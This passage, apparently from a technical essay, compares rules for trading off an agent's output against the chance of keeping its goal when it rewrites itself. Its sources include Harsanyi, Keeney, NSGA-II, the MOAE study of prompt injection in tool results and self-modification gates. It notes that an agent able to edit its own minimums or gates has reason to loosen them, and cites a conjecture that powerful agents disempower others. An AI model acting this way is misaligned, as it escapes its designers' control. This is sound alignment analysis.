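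The same thing can happen with paper clips. At a weight of 0.1 on performance, A scores 9.1 and C only 1.9, so the designer might think the goal was well protected. But if the agent later finds a rewrite that produces 100 units a day and is certain to destroy the goal, that rewrite scores 10, more than A.

A common remedy is to rescale each score so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. The units then no longer matter, but the ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. With A, B and D on the list and equal weights, B comes first:

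| Option | Rescaled sum without C | Rescaled sum with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| C | not available | 0.50 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Adding C puts A ahead of B, although neither A nor B has changed. Even D, which nobody should choose, affects the result, since A and B tie when they are the only options. Fixing the ends of the scales in advance, say at 0 and 10, prevents these changes in ranking but brings back a fixed exchange rate between the two aims.

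A fixed exchange rate has some merit here, because if the designer really values output at that rate, an extreme choice is the right response to an extreme option. But a designer who has only thought about outputs up to 10 may have no settled view about an output of 100.

### Aims that may have no exchange rate

These objections all allow that there may be a correct exchange rate, even if it varies or is hard to find. Eckersley argues that some aims may have no exchange rate at all. When a person cannot say which of two outcomes is better, systems that learn from human judgements usually treat this as a lack of information or a near tie. Eckersley adds that the person may be torn between aims that cannot be traded off against each other.

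Being torn between two options is different from thinking they are equally good. Someone who thinks A and C are equally good should prefer A if its output rises from 1 to 1.1, because any improvement breaks a tie. Someone torn between making more clips and keeping the goal may still be unable to choose after that improvement.

Eckersley's case rests on impossibility theorems from population ethics, particularly those of the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One theorem combines four conditions that each sound reasonable:

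1. Take a population of equally and very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding people whose lives are barely worth living does not make the outcome worse.
2. If enough people have been added, an equal population of the same total size, with everyone slightly better off than the added people, is at least as good as this unequal one.
3. Making everyone in the equal population better off by the same small amount makes the outcome better.
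4. Some population of equally and very happy people is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low welfare.

If the first population is the one described in the fourth condition, the other three conditions imply that some population with very low welfare is better. The fourth condition rules this out, so no complete ranking satisfies all four.

Eckersley's first proposal is to use a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. Someone comparing the paper clip rewrites could make a similar circle of judgements. They might judge B better than A because it makes five times as many clips, C better than B because it doubles output again, and A better than C because C will probably destroy the goal. They cannot leave only the last comparison undecided, because the first two judgements imply that C is better than A. Eckersley proves that resolving any such circle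 requires leaving at least two comparisons undecided.

His second proposal is to attach probabilities to the comparisons, such as a 70% probability that one outcome is better than another. This doesn't remove the conflict either. Every complete ranking of A, B and C violates at least one of the three judgements above, so the probabilities of violating each judgement add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is a third or more. For a circle of $n$ judgements, Eckersley's lower bound on the largest of these probabilities is $1/n$.

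An agent that cannot rank its options still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it might do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the undecided options as equally good, or do research that could settle the matter. If it can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it could take the most likely one when that option leads by a set margin, and ask for supervision otherwise. He admits that none of these strategies is ideal. For an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself, doing nothing means choosing A, which gives retention complete priority.

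Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should not use objectives that rank every pair of outcomes. He also conjectures that powerful agents with certain and open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others. His theorems concern the welfare of populations, but he expects similar conflicts between almost any competing aims. Output and retention alone do not produce an impossibility, however, because multiplying the two scores gives a complete ranking without circles, and it never ranks a dominated option first among those in the table. A person who makes the three circular judgements about A, B and C might have reason to leave two of them open, or might have made a mistake.

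He also thinks that non-linear formulas, and schemes in which different ethical theories vote, contain a version of the exchange-rate problem, so his argument gives no reason to prefer curved scales to straight ones. If he is right, taking logarithms would not be enough to avoid the problem.

### Harsanyi's defence of adding up

The best argument for using a weighted sum comes from expected-utility theory, a theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s. If a person's preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. One condition, usually called independence, is that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which one the person prefers.

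The economist John Harsanyi applied this theory to a group of people. The theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, has three premises, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states in terms of what is better or worse for each person:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person satisfies expected-utility theory.
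2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies it too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Overall utility is therefore a sum of the individual utilities, given suitable scales. We can apply the theorem to a single agent by replacing the people with aims. One ranking of lotteries is based only on output, a second is based only on retention, and a third represents the agent's overall preferences.

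The third premise implies that two lotteries with the same expected utility on every individual ranking are equally good overall. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, state the theorem with this weaker premise, which is enough to show how the proof works. Let $U_P$ and $U_R$ be a lottery's expected utilities for output and retention, and let $V$ be its overall expected utility.

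1. Lotteries with the same $U_P$ and $U_R$ also have the same $V$. So $V$ depends only on those two numbers, and we can write $V = f(U_P, U_R)$.
2. Take two lotteries whose pairs of expected utilities are $a$ and $b$. A lottery that gives the first with probability $q$ and the second otherwise has the pair $qa + (1-q)b$.
3. The overall expected utility of this mixture is the same average of the two overall utilities, so

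$$f(qa + (1-q)b) = q f(a) + (1-q) f(b).$$

4. A function with this property for all mixtures has a flat graph, with no curves or corners. It therefore has the form

$$f(U_P, U_R) = c + w_P U_P + w_R U_R.$$

The constant $c$ does not affect any choice. With Harsanyi's stronger third premise, the weights can also be positive. Addition appears in none of the premises, but together they imply a weighted sum of utilities, so anyone who accepts all three and rejects the sum is inconsistent. Skalse and Abate prove a related result for agents trained on rewards, allowing for infinitely many possible courses of events.

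The theorem shows that weights exist for utilities that already satisfy expected-utility theory. It does not provide the weights or apply directly to raw scores. Greaves points out that utilities of this kind have no fixed unit or zero. If $u$ represents a ranking of lotteries, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$. A sum that is correct on one choice of scales is therefore generally wrong on another.

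Harsanyi's approach offers a way to choose between curved and straight scales by asking about gambles on one aim with the other held fixed. Suppose someone can toss a coin for an output of either 1 or 10. If their utility for output is the output itself, the toss is as good as a certain output of 5.5. If their utility is the logarithm of output, the toss is only as good as a certain output of about 3.2. The certain output they consider as good as the toss is therefore evidence about the curve.

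The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not shown that these utilities measure wellbeing, so his sum need not be the one utilitarians want. Greaves replies that words like "wellbeing" did not refer to one precise quantity before decision theory, and that Harsanyi was entitled to make them precise in this way. That reply would be less convincing for paper clips, because clips per day and the chance of keeping a goal are already definite quantities without considering gambles, and the theorem does not make utility proportional to either.

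### Two coin tosses that test for addition

There is a separate question about whether the third premise is true of these two aims. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most procedures for rating people and products rely on some form of independence between the measures, often without saying so, and gave a definition in terms of gambles. For output and retention, the test compares two fair coin tosses:

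| Coin | Heads (performance, retention) | Tails (performance, retention) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (10, 10) | (0, 0) |
| Second | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |

Each coin gives an even chance of 10 or 0 on performance, and an even chance of 10 or 0 on retention. They differ only in how the scores are paired. The first coin gives 10 on both or 0 on both, while the second gives 10 on one and 0 on the other.

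An additive utility function ignores this difference. Suppose the utility of a score pair is $g(p) + h(r)$, where $g$ and $h$ can be any functions at all. Both coins then have an expected utility of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,g(10) + g(0) + h(10) + h(0)\,].$$

The implication also runs the other way, as Fishburn (1965), in *Independence, Trade-Offs, and Transformations in Bivariate Utility Functions*, shows for two attributes. If someone is indifferent between all pairs of coins built like these, with $p$ and $r$ in place of the tens, then

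$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(p, r) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(0, 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}u(p, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(0, r).$$

Doubling and rearranging gives

$$u(p, r) = u(p, 0) + u(0, r) - u(0, 0),$$

which is a function of $p$ plus a function of $r$.

An agent that values output only if its goal survives prefers the first coin, which gives it an even chance of making ten units a day in pursuit of that goal. With the second coin, it either loses the goal or keeps it and makes nothing, so neither outcome gives it anything it values.

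Taking logarithms cannot accommodate this preference. The logarithm of 0 is not a finite number, but the same comparison works with 1 in place of 0:

| Rule | Toss for (10, 10) or (1, 1) | Toss for (10, 1) or (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on the scores | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Equal weights on the logarithms | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of the scores | 50.5 | 10 |

Adding logarithms and multiplying scores always rank options the same way when the outcome is certain, but they rank these gambles differently. A weighted sum on a curved scale can therefore rank B first in the table and still give the wrong answer about the coins.

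### Measuring the interaction between the aims

Multi-attribute utility theory, which deals with preferences over outcomes that have several measured features, allows for this kind of interaction. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, considers a decision maker whose attitude to gambles on either attribute is the same whatever the fixed level of the other. He proves that the utility of the two together is a sum plus, at most, one term that multiplies them. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, puts all the utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. If (0, 0) has utility 0 and (10, 10) has utility 1, his formula for two attributes comes to

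$$u = k_P u_P + k_R u_R + (1 - k_P - k_R)\,u_P u_R.$$

Here $u_P$ and $u_R$ are the separate utilities of output and retention. The constant $k_P$ is the utility of (10, 0), where output is high but the goal is lost, and $k_R$ is the utility of (0, 10), where the agent keeps its goal but produces no output.

The first coin in the test has an expected utility of ½, and the second has $(k_P + k_R)/2$. A person is indifferent between them only if the two constants add up to 1, and then the last term disappears. If the constants add up to less than 1, each aim is worth more when the other goes well. If both constants are 0, only the product is left. Keeney excludes this case by requiring each constant to be greater than 0.

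The interaction does not have to be that strong for B to win. Suppose both constants are 0.2 and the separate utilities are the scores divided by 10. B then has a utility of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for each of A and C. Tossing a coin between A and C also gives an expected utility of 0.28, although its average scores are higher than B's on both aims.

According to Fishburn and Keeney (1975), if overall utility has no upper or lower limit, formulas of this kind must either be additive or reverse someone's preferences over some attribute. For example, a very low utility on one attribute could make the interaction so negative that more of the other attribute made things worse. This is a reason to use a sum in some problems, but it doesn't apply here, because output cannot fall below zero and a chance always lies between 0% and 100%.

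In practice, analysts find the constants by interviewing the decision maker. The standard guide to these methods is Raiffa and Keeney's *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975). Keeney had tried them on the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts, who had to balance shortages against letting blood expire. He checked the independence conditions before choosing a formula, and thought the result described her preferences reasonably well. Keeney also describes Yntema and Klem's study of how twenty Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings from cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Yntema and Klem chose a formula with interaction terms, compared its predictions with each pilot's choices between forty pairs of situations, and considered the match satisfactory.

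Questions about gambles can be hard to answer reliably. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) shows that, if the multiplicative model holds, two simple trade-off judgements are enough to determine whether it is additive, however many attributes there are.

### The premise that the agent rejects

An agent that prefers the first coin can still satisfy expected-utility theory. The theory's independence condition concerns mixtures of lotteries, whereas Fishburn's test concerns whether the value of one attribute depends on another. For example, an agent that maximises the average product of its two scores satisfies the independence condition but fails Fishburn's test. Fishburn and Wakker (1995) trace the history of these ideas as separate conditions in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*.

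If the two scores stand in for Harsanyi's utilities, the agent therefore accepts his first two premises and rejects the third. The third premise requires the agent to be indifferent between the coins, because they have the same expected output and the same expected retention. Some of Harsanyi's critics reject the premise on similar grounds when the utilities belong to people. Greaves notes that someone who thinks equality matters in itself has a principled reason to reject it, since they may prefer a gamble in which two people do equally well or badly to one in which one person's gain is always the other's loss.

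Replacing each score with a function of that score does not let the agent keep the premise, because the coins still have equal expected utilities on both aims. At least one of the utilities would have to depend on both scores, for example by counting output only when the goal survives. Harsanyi's theorem would then justify a weighted sum of those utilities, but not of the two columns in the table.

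## Ways to choose a compromise without fixed weights

Several common rules select the limited rewrite B, which no weighted sum can rank first because it lies in a dent in the frontier. Instead of an exchange rate, these rules use a minimum, a target or a formula other than a plain sum. The results below assume that the agent must choose a single option. If it could toss a fair coin between A and C, and the rules used average scores, the coin toss would average 5.5 on both objectives and usually beat B, which scores 5 on both.

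### Minimums

One alternative is for a designer to choose one objective and set a minimum for it. The agent rules out every option below that minimum, then picks the remaining option that scores highest on the other objective. A minimum of 5 on retention excludes C and D, and the agent picks B because it has a higher output than A. With a minimum of 6, only A remains.

Engineers use the name "ε-constraint method" for minimising one cost while setting an upper limit on every other cost. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* presents the method in this form alongside the weighted sum.

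Unlike a pair of weights, a minimum retention score can be set to pick out any Pareto-optimal option. If the minimum equals that option's retention score, no other option that meets it can produce more, because it would then dominate the first. Researchers can therefore map a frontier by changing the minimum in steps, as *Using optimal control to understand complex metabolic pathways* does. For the adjustable rewrite, whose retention score is $10 - p^2/10$, minimums of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 give outputs of 10, 8.9, 7.7, 6.3, 4.5 and 0. These minimums spread the results along the frontier much better than evenly spaced weights did.

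The method gives no answer if the minimum is higher than any option can reach. It can also produce ties. For example, if a designer maximises retention and sets the minimum output at zero, option A ties with option E, which keeps the goal but never makes a clip.

### Strict priority

Someone who thinks one aim always comes first can rank the options by that aim and use the other only to break ties. This gives A if retention comes first and C if performance does. For any finite list of options, a weighted sum with a small enough weight on the second aim gives the same result, so strict priority can't select B either.

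Exact ties are rare, so the second aim hardly ever affects the choice. A rewrite with a 99.9% chance of keeping the goal and an output of 1,000 units would lose to A. With the adjustable rewrite, giving priority to retention means producing nothing, since even the smallest rewrite carries some risk.

A threshold makes the rule less extreme. If all retention scores above 5 count as 5, A and B tie on retention and B wins on output. The rule then resembles a minimum of 5, but it still selects an option when none reaches the threshold. If only C and D were available, a minimum of 5 would rule out both, whereas the priority rule would choose D for its higher retention.

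Either way, the choice depends heavily on which side of 5 an option falls. A rewrite with a retention score of 4.9 loses to B even if it makes 1,000 units a day. A rewrite that is certain to keep the goal also loses to B if it makes 4.99 units a day, because retention above the threshold earns no credit.

### Shortfalls, lowest scores and products

Three further rules combine the scores in ways that favour balanced options:

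| Option | Larger shortfall from (10, 10) | Lower of the two scores | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no change | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| B, limited rewrite | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| C, full rewrite | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| D, clumsy rewrite | 6 | 4 | 16 |

The *Chebyshev rule* picks the option whose larger shortfall from a reference point is smallest. *Improved multi-objective differential evolution algorithm based on a decomposition strategy* gives a version that weights the shortfalls and often uses the best scores found so far as the reference point. The *maximin rule* picks the option whose lower score is highest, the *product rule* picks the one whose scores have the largest product, and all three rules pick B.

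The Chebyshev rule can select B even with unequal weights. With weight $\lambda$ on the output shortfall and $1-\lambda$ on the retention shortfall, it selects B whenever $\lambda$ is between 5/14 and 9/14. Points with the same largest shortfall lie on an L-shaped line, whose corner can reach into a dent that the straight line of a weighted sum can't reach.

The agreement between the three rules depends on the units. Suppose a designer measures retention in percentage points instead of tenths, without adjusting anything else:

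| Rule | Choice with retention in tenths | Choice with retention in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, equal weights | B | A |
| Maximin | B | C |
| Product | B | B |

Expressing retention in percentage points makes every loss of retention a larger number, so the Chebyshev rule selects the unchanged agent. It also makes every retention score larger, so output becomes the lower score for A and B, and maximin selects the full rewrite. The product rule's choice stays the same because multiplying every retention score by ten multiplies every product by ten.

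The reference point can also cause trouble. If the agent finds a rewrite that makes 100 units a day but is certain to destroy the goal, the ideal point moves from (10, 10) to (100, 10). Every other option is now at least 90 units short on output. The rewrite wins because its largest shortfall is only 10, on retention. Keeping the reference point where the designer put it avoids this particular jump.

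The Chebyshev and maximin rules can also tie a dominated option with the one that dominates it. A rewrite scoring (5, 7) would dominate B, but for both options the lower of the two scores is 5 and the largest shortfall is 5. The product rule would favor the rewrite, but it needs scores measured from a true zero, because two losses of 3 would multiply to 9 and count as a gain.

### Targets

Goal programming, which Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson first used in 1955, measures shortfalls from targets that someone states outright. (The "goals" in its name are these targets.) Suppose the targets are 6 units a day and a retention score of 8:

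| Option | Output shortfall | Retention shortfall | Sum | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

B ranks first whether the designer adds the shortfalls or compares only each option's larger shortfall. If the retention target takes strict priority, A ranks first because only A meets it.

The results depend heavily on how high the targets are. With targets of 10 and 10, no option exceeds either target, so adding the shortfalls amounts to a weighted sum again, and A and C tie ahead of B. With targets of 4 and 4, neither B nor D has a shortfall, so the method could choose D. A common remedy is to check afterwards whether another option dominates the chosen one.

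*Satisficing* means accepting any option that meets all the targets. If the targets are 5 and 5, only B qualifies. If they are 4 and 4, the agent takes whichever of B and D it finds first. Once it has met its targets, the agent can stop searching and has no reason to attempt a more drastic rewrite. But no option meets targets of 6 and 8, so someone would have to lower them or tell the agent to keep looking.

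### An early test with learning agents

In a 2021 workshop paper, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested non-linear rules on agents that were supposed to do a task without causing damage. The agents learned by trial and error in four small grid worlds. In the first, an agent carried bottles along a corridor and sometimes dropped one, which broke. In the second, dropped bottles stayed intact and the agent could pick them up again. In the third, the agent pushed a box that could get stuck in a corner, and in the fourth, it was supposed to close doors behind it. Each agent received one reward for performance and another, called alignment, for avoiding damage.

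Smith and colleagues compared five rules. One gave priority to alignment up to a threshold and then to performance. The other four put rewards through a curve before combining them. The curve that did best overall was

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0,\\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With this formula, a gain of 3 adds about 1.4 to the total, while a loss of 3 subtracts about 19. An agent using it will therefore give up a lot of performance to avoid serious damage.

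Each world had nine versions. One used the original rewards, and the others multiplied either the performance reward or the alignment reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. After 5,000 rounds of training, all the rules did about equally well, so the comparison concerned mistakes made while learning. In the world with breakable bottles, the curve averaged 5.38 points when performance rewards were 100 times larger, against 2.04 for the threshold rule. When alignment rewards were 100 times larger, the curve averaged −4.33, against −0.21 for the threshold rule. The paper's claim that the threshold rule did worst at all scales with breakable bottles doesn't match its table, where two other rules scored lower with the original rewards.

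The scoring method limits what we can learn about compromises from the study. The points came from a weighted sum in which one unit of alignment was worth 10 to 50 units of performance, depending on the world. The results therefore compare how quickly agents using different rules learned to score well under fixed weights. The curve is also additive, so, like a sum of logarithms, it can't express a preference for both aims succeeding together. And the agents applied the rules at every step of a sequence, which raises further problems for non-linear rules.

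Smith and colleagues also discuss a problem they call decision paralysis. Suppose a designer scores each paper clip rewrite by the change it makes. Rewrite A scores 0 on both objectives, while rewrite B gains 4 units of output and loses 0.5 of retention. Maximin then selects A, and it would select A over any rewrite that carried the slightest risk to the goal. With dozens of objectives, almost every action makes something worse, so doing nothing nearly always scores best. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a human for help when a non-linear rule blocks an action that a linear rule would have chosen and no other usable plan remains.

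### Finding the frontier before choosing

All of these rules require someone to state a preference before seeing the options. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) also describes methods where the person chooses after the trade-offs have been found, or states preferences at several points during the search.

When there are too many options to list, researchers often look for the frontier with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly varies the better ones. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, describe one of the best-known, NSGA-II. Each round works as follows:

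1. The algorithm combines and randomly alters the current $N$ candidates to make $N$ new ones, and pools the old with the new.
2. It counts how many others dominate each candidate. Those with a count of zero form the first front.
3. It sets these aside and lowers the counts of the candidates they dominate. Any whose count drops to zero form the second front, and so on.
4. It fills the $N$ places in the next population front by front. If a front is too big for the places left, candidates far from their neighbours go in first.

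In the paper clip table, A, B and C form the first front. Only B dominates D, so D's count drops from one to zero once B is set aside, and D forms the second front. With three places, the algorithm would keep A, B and C. With only two, it would keep A and C, because it always ranks the two ends of a front first when choosing by distance. A small population can therefore lose a compromise like B, even if that is the one someone wanted.

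NSGA-II, an algorithm by Deb and colleagues, reduced the work of sorting candidates so that it grows with the square of the population size rather than the cube. On most of their test problems, it found a better spread of candidates than two rival algorithms and came closer to the true frontier. It still outputs a set of options, so choosing one requires another rule or a person.

### Keeping several compromises open in language-model agents

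*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language-model agents. It revises a short set of instructions for planning, using tools, checking results and stopping, without changing the model's parameters. For each request, the agent first makes a complete attempt with default instructions. An evaluator then scores the attempt on task performance, the quality of the steps taken, and safety risk. Safety risk measures how far text planted in tool results influenced the agent. It is the closest of the three to goal retention, because an agent that follows planted instructions is no longer acting on the user's goal.

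A second model then writes three new sets of instructions, each meant to improve one objective, and the agent tries each one. After another round of three, there are seven attempts. The method keeps every non-dominated candidate until the end, when it combines two of the rules above. It discards candidates that did worse than the first attempt on task performance or safety, then applies strict priority to the rest, with step quality first, safety second and task performance third.

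The results for one model, Gemma-4-31B, on 180 travel-planning requests show how different the candidates were:

| Method | Task score | Step quality | Safety risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0.748 | 0.962 | 0.304 |
| Search with equal weights | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.207 |
| MOAE, final choice | 0.844 | 0.974 | 0.208 |
| MOAE, highest task score | 0.871 | 0.983 | 0.247 |
| MOAE, lowest risk | 0.650 | 0.913 | 0.063 |

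The last three rows come from the same search, so a user who cared more about safety could choose differently without repeating the search. Jiang and colleagues also tried three unequal sets of weights. None reached the task score of MOAE's final choice, although the set that favoured safety brought risk down to 0.142. On two other models, MOAE again beat equal weights on task score and step quality, but its risk was lower on only one of them.

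In a separate test with 64 cases on the model Qwen3-30B, planted instructions succeeded in 9.4% of single attempts. Picking the best of seven independent attempts reduced this to 7.8%, and none succeeded in the attempts MOAE chose.

Keeping non-dominated candidates probably explains only a small part of the advantage over weights. When Jiang and colleagues removed that feature, the gain in task score over a single attempt fell from 0.096 to 0.087. Removing the targeted revision of instructions reduced it to 0.044. The search also used about seven times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a single attempt. Only 13.9% of requests produced a new candidate that beat the first attempt on all three objectives, so for most requests the final choice was better on at most two objectives, and sometimes on none.

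### Two gates for self-modification

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proposes a rule for systems that rewrite how they learn. The rule limits a system's capacity, meaning how flexibly it can fit data, instead of giving capacity a weight. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. If a family can fit any labels, a good fit to past examples is little evidence that it will predict new ones well.

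Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that separates two kinds of data points with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its measure of success. Each increase can look worthwhile, but without a cap the learner's capacity grows forever. They prove that a general guarantee of learning from limited data still holds if and only if there is an upper limit on the capacity of everything the agent could turn itself into, taken together. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. A family with a single predictor has a VC dimension (a measure of capacity) of zero, but an agent free to switch among all such families could fit anything.

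The rule accepts an edit only if it passes two gates:

- **Validation:** on data held back from training, the error rate must fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$.
- **Capacity:** the new family of predictors must lie inside a fixed larger family whose capacity is at most $K$.

The margin $\tau$ is the improvement that the designer wants to guarantee. The allowance $\varepsilon$ is large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every predictor in the capped family is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. If $R$ is true error and $\hat R$ is measured error, an accepted edit therefore satisfies

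$$R_{\text{new}} \le \hat R_{\text{new}} + \varepsilon \le \hat R_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon - \tau \le R_{\text{old}} - \tau.$$

Each accepted edit thus lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, which also limits the number of edits. An agent that starts with a 30% error rate can make at most ten edits if the lowest possible rate under the cap is 10% and $\tau$ is two percentage points.

The allowance can make the first gate very strict. Leaving out constants, it is about $\sqrt{K/n}$ for capacity $K$ and $n$ validation examples. A capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples give roughly 0.1, so an edit would have to cut the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. With a capacity of a billion, the same allowance would require 100 billion examples. Wang and colleagues accept that modern neural networks often do far better than these worst-case bounds suggest, but argue that a system that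 keeps enlarging itself has no general guarantee that this will continue. The proofs also assume that examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true for an agent acting in the world.

Neither gate measures goal retention. The full rewrite C has a 90% chance of destroying the goal, yet it could pass both gates if it reduced prediction errors and stayed under the cap. The rule protects the ability to learn, and that ability may even make a goal easier to change. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* argues that correction depends on this ability, because human feedback works by teaching the system. A system that can no longer generalise from a limited amount of feedback is therefore hard to correct.

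The gates also need protection from the agent, which may have a reason to relax the cap if it can edit them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, having an outside party enforce them, or requiring every edit to the gates to preserve the same cap. They do not claim to have fully solved the problem of protecting the gates.

### The value judgement in each rule

A defender of weighted sums can object that these rules only move the judgement about what matters to a less visible place. Eckersley's complaint that non-linear formulas have their own version of the exchange-rate problem points the same way. Each rule does contain such a judgement:

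| Rule | Judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum or threshold | How low the chance of keeping the goal may fall | The designer, in advance |
| Strict priority | No gain on the second aim makes up for any loss on the first | The designer, in advance |
| Chebyshev | What counts as ideal and how to compare shortfalls | The designer, though new options can move a recalculated ideal |
| Maximin | Which scores on the two aims count as equally bad | Whoever chooses the units |
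| Product | Doubling one score makes up for halving the other | Whoever chooses the formula |
| Targets | What is good enough and how to compare misses | Whoever states the targets |
| Frontier first | Which objectives to score, then which option to take | The designer of the scores, then the person choosing |
| Two gates | How much capacity to allow and how much evidence to require | Whoever controls the gates |

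On a frontier without dents, anyone who picks a rule accepts an exchange rate between performance and retention, whether or not they calculate it. For the adjustable rewrite, a minimum retention score of 5 gives an output of about 7.1, where one more unit would lower retention by about 1.4 tenths. The product rule gives an output of about 5.8, where one more unit would lower retention by about 1.2 tenths. A weighted sum would make the first choice with a weight of 0.59 on performance and the second with a weight of 0.54.

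Choosing from the frontier doesn't remove weights entirely, because the scores can include them. MOAE's measure of step quality is a weighted sum of four parts, with weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. Someone still had to set these weights, although they mattered little in Jiang and colleagues' tests, where other weights left 91.7% of the final choices unchanged.

Every rule requires judgements of value, as the objection says, but people may find some of these judgements easier to make than others, so weights aren't necessarily just as good. A designer might be confident that the chance of keeping the goal should be at least 50%, without knowing how many clips an extra 0.1 of probability is worth. Someone who chooses from the frontier can also see B before deciding, whereas adjusting weights would never reveal it.

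It also matters whether the agent can change the designer's judgement. Suppose a designer tells the agent to maximise output with a minimum retention score of 5, but the agent can edit that minimum. Lowering it to 1 would let the agent choose C and double its output from 5 to 10. If the agent cares only about output, it has a reason to lower the minimum.

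## How repeated decisions change the problem

So far the agent has made one choice among a few rewrites. Most agents make many choices in a row, and the results add up. This changes little for an agent that maximises a weighted sum. But if an agent must meet a minimum score, or maximises its lowest score or the product of its scores, its best next step can depend on what it has already achieved, and the usual methods of planning and learning can go wrong.

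### Decisions with several rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually treats a series of decisions as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. "Markov" means that the probability of each outcome depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

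In a *multi-objective* Markov decision process, each reward is a list of numbers, or vector, with one number for each objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define it by six parts:

- a set of states and a set of actions
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- the probability of starting in each state
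- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, that makes later rewards count for less
- a reward function that gives a vector $\mathbf{r}$ at each step.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected total of its discounted rewards, which is also a vector:

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\right].$$

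One policy dominates another if its vector does, just as with the rewrites in the table.

Output fits this framework easily because clips add up from day to day, but goal retention doesn't because chances multiply. Two limited rewrites in a row, each with a 50% chance of keeping the goal, leave a 25% chance. A designer could instead record in the state whether the goal has survived and give one retention point for each day it has. But the total would then measure how long the agent keeps its goal, not how likely it is to have it at the end. Over ten days, an agent with a 50% chance of losing its goal at the start, and no risk after that, averages five points. An agent that is certain to lose its goal after five days also gets five points, even though it has no chance of having the goal at the end.

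### Why a weighted sum works one step at a time

An agent with four possible actions and 20 steps to plan has about a trillion sequences to compare. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids most of that work. For a single reward, it gives the best value obtainable from a state $s$ as

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^*(s')\,\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The agent can work backwards, finding the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow. It can ignore whatever it earned earlier, because that amount is the same whichever action it takes now.

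A weighted sum preserves this shortcut. Multiplying the total rewards by the weights gives the same number as multiplying each step's rewards by the weights and then adding up:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \dots) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_2 + \dots$$

A designer can therefore turn each vector into one number as it arrives and solve an ordinary single-reward problem. Roijers and colleagues explain that some optimal policy then always takes the same action in the same state, so the agent needs neither memory nor randomness.

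Non-linear rules generally lack this property. Roijers and colleagues give the example of the Chebyshev rule, which scores an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from a reference point. Suppose the reference point is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5, and an agent receives (0, 3) and then (3, 0). Without discounting, its total is (3, 3), so it has no shortfall. If the steps are scored separately, each falls short by 3 on one objective, which gives a weighted shortfall of 1.5 per step and 3 altogether. (Their version of the rule has a small extra term that makes the sum 3.03.) An agent that added up the shortfalls of its steps would prefer to receive (1, 1) twice, for a sum of 2, even though its total of (2, 2) would fall short on both objectives.

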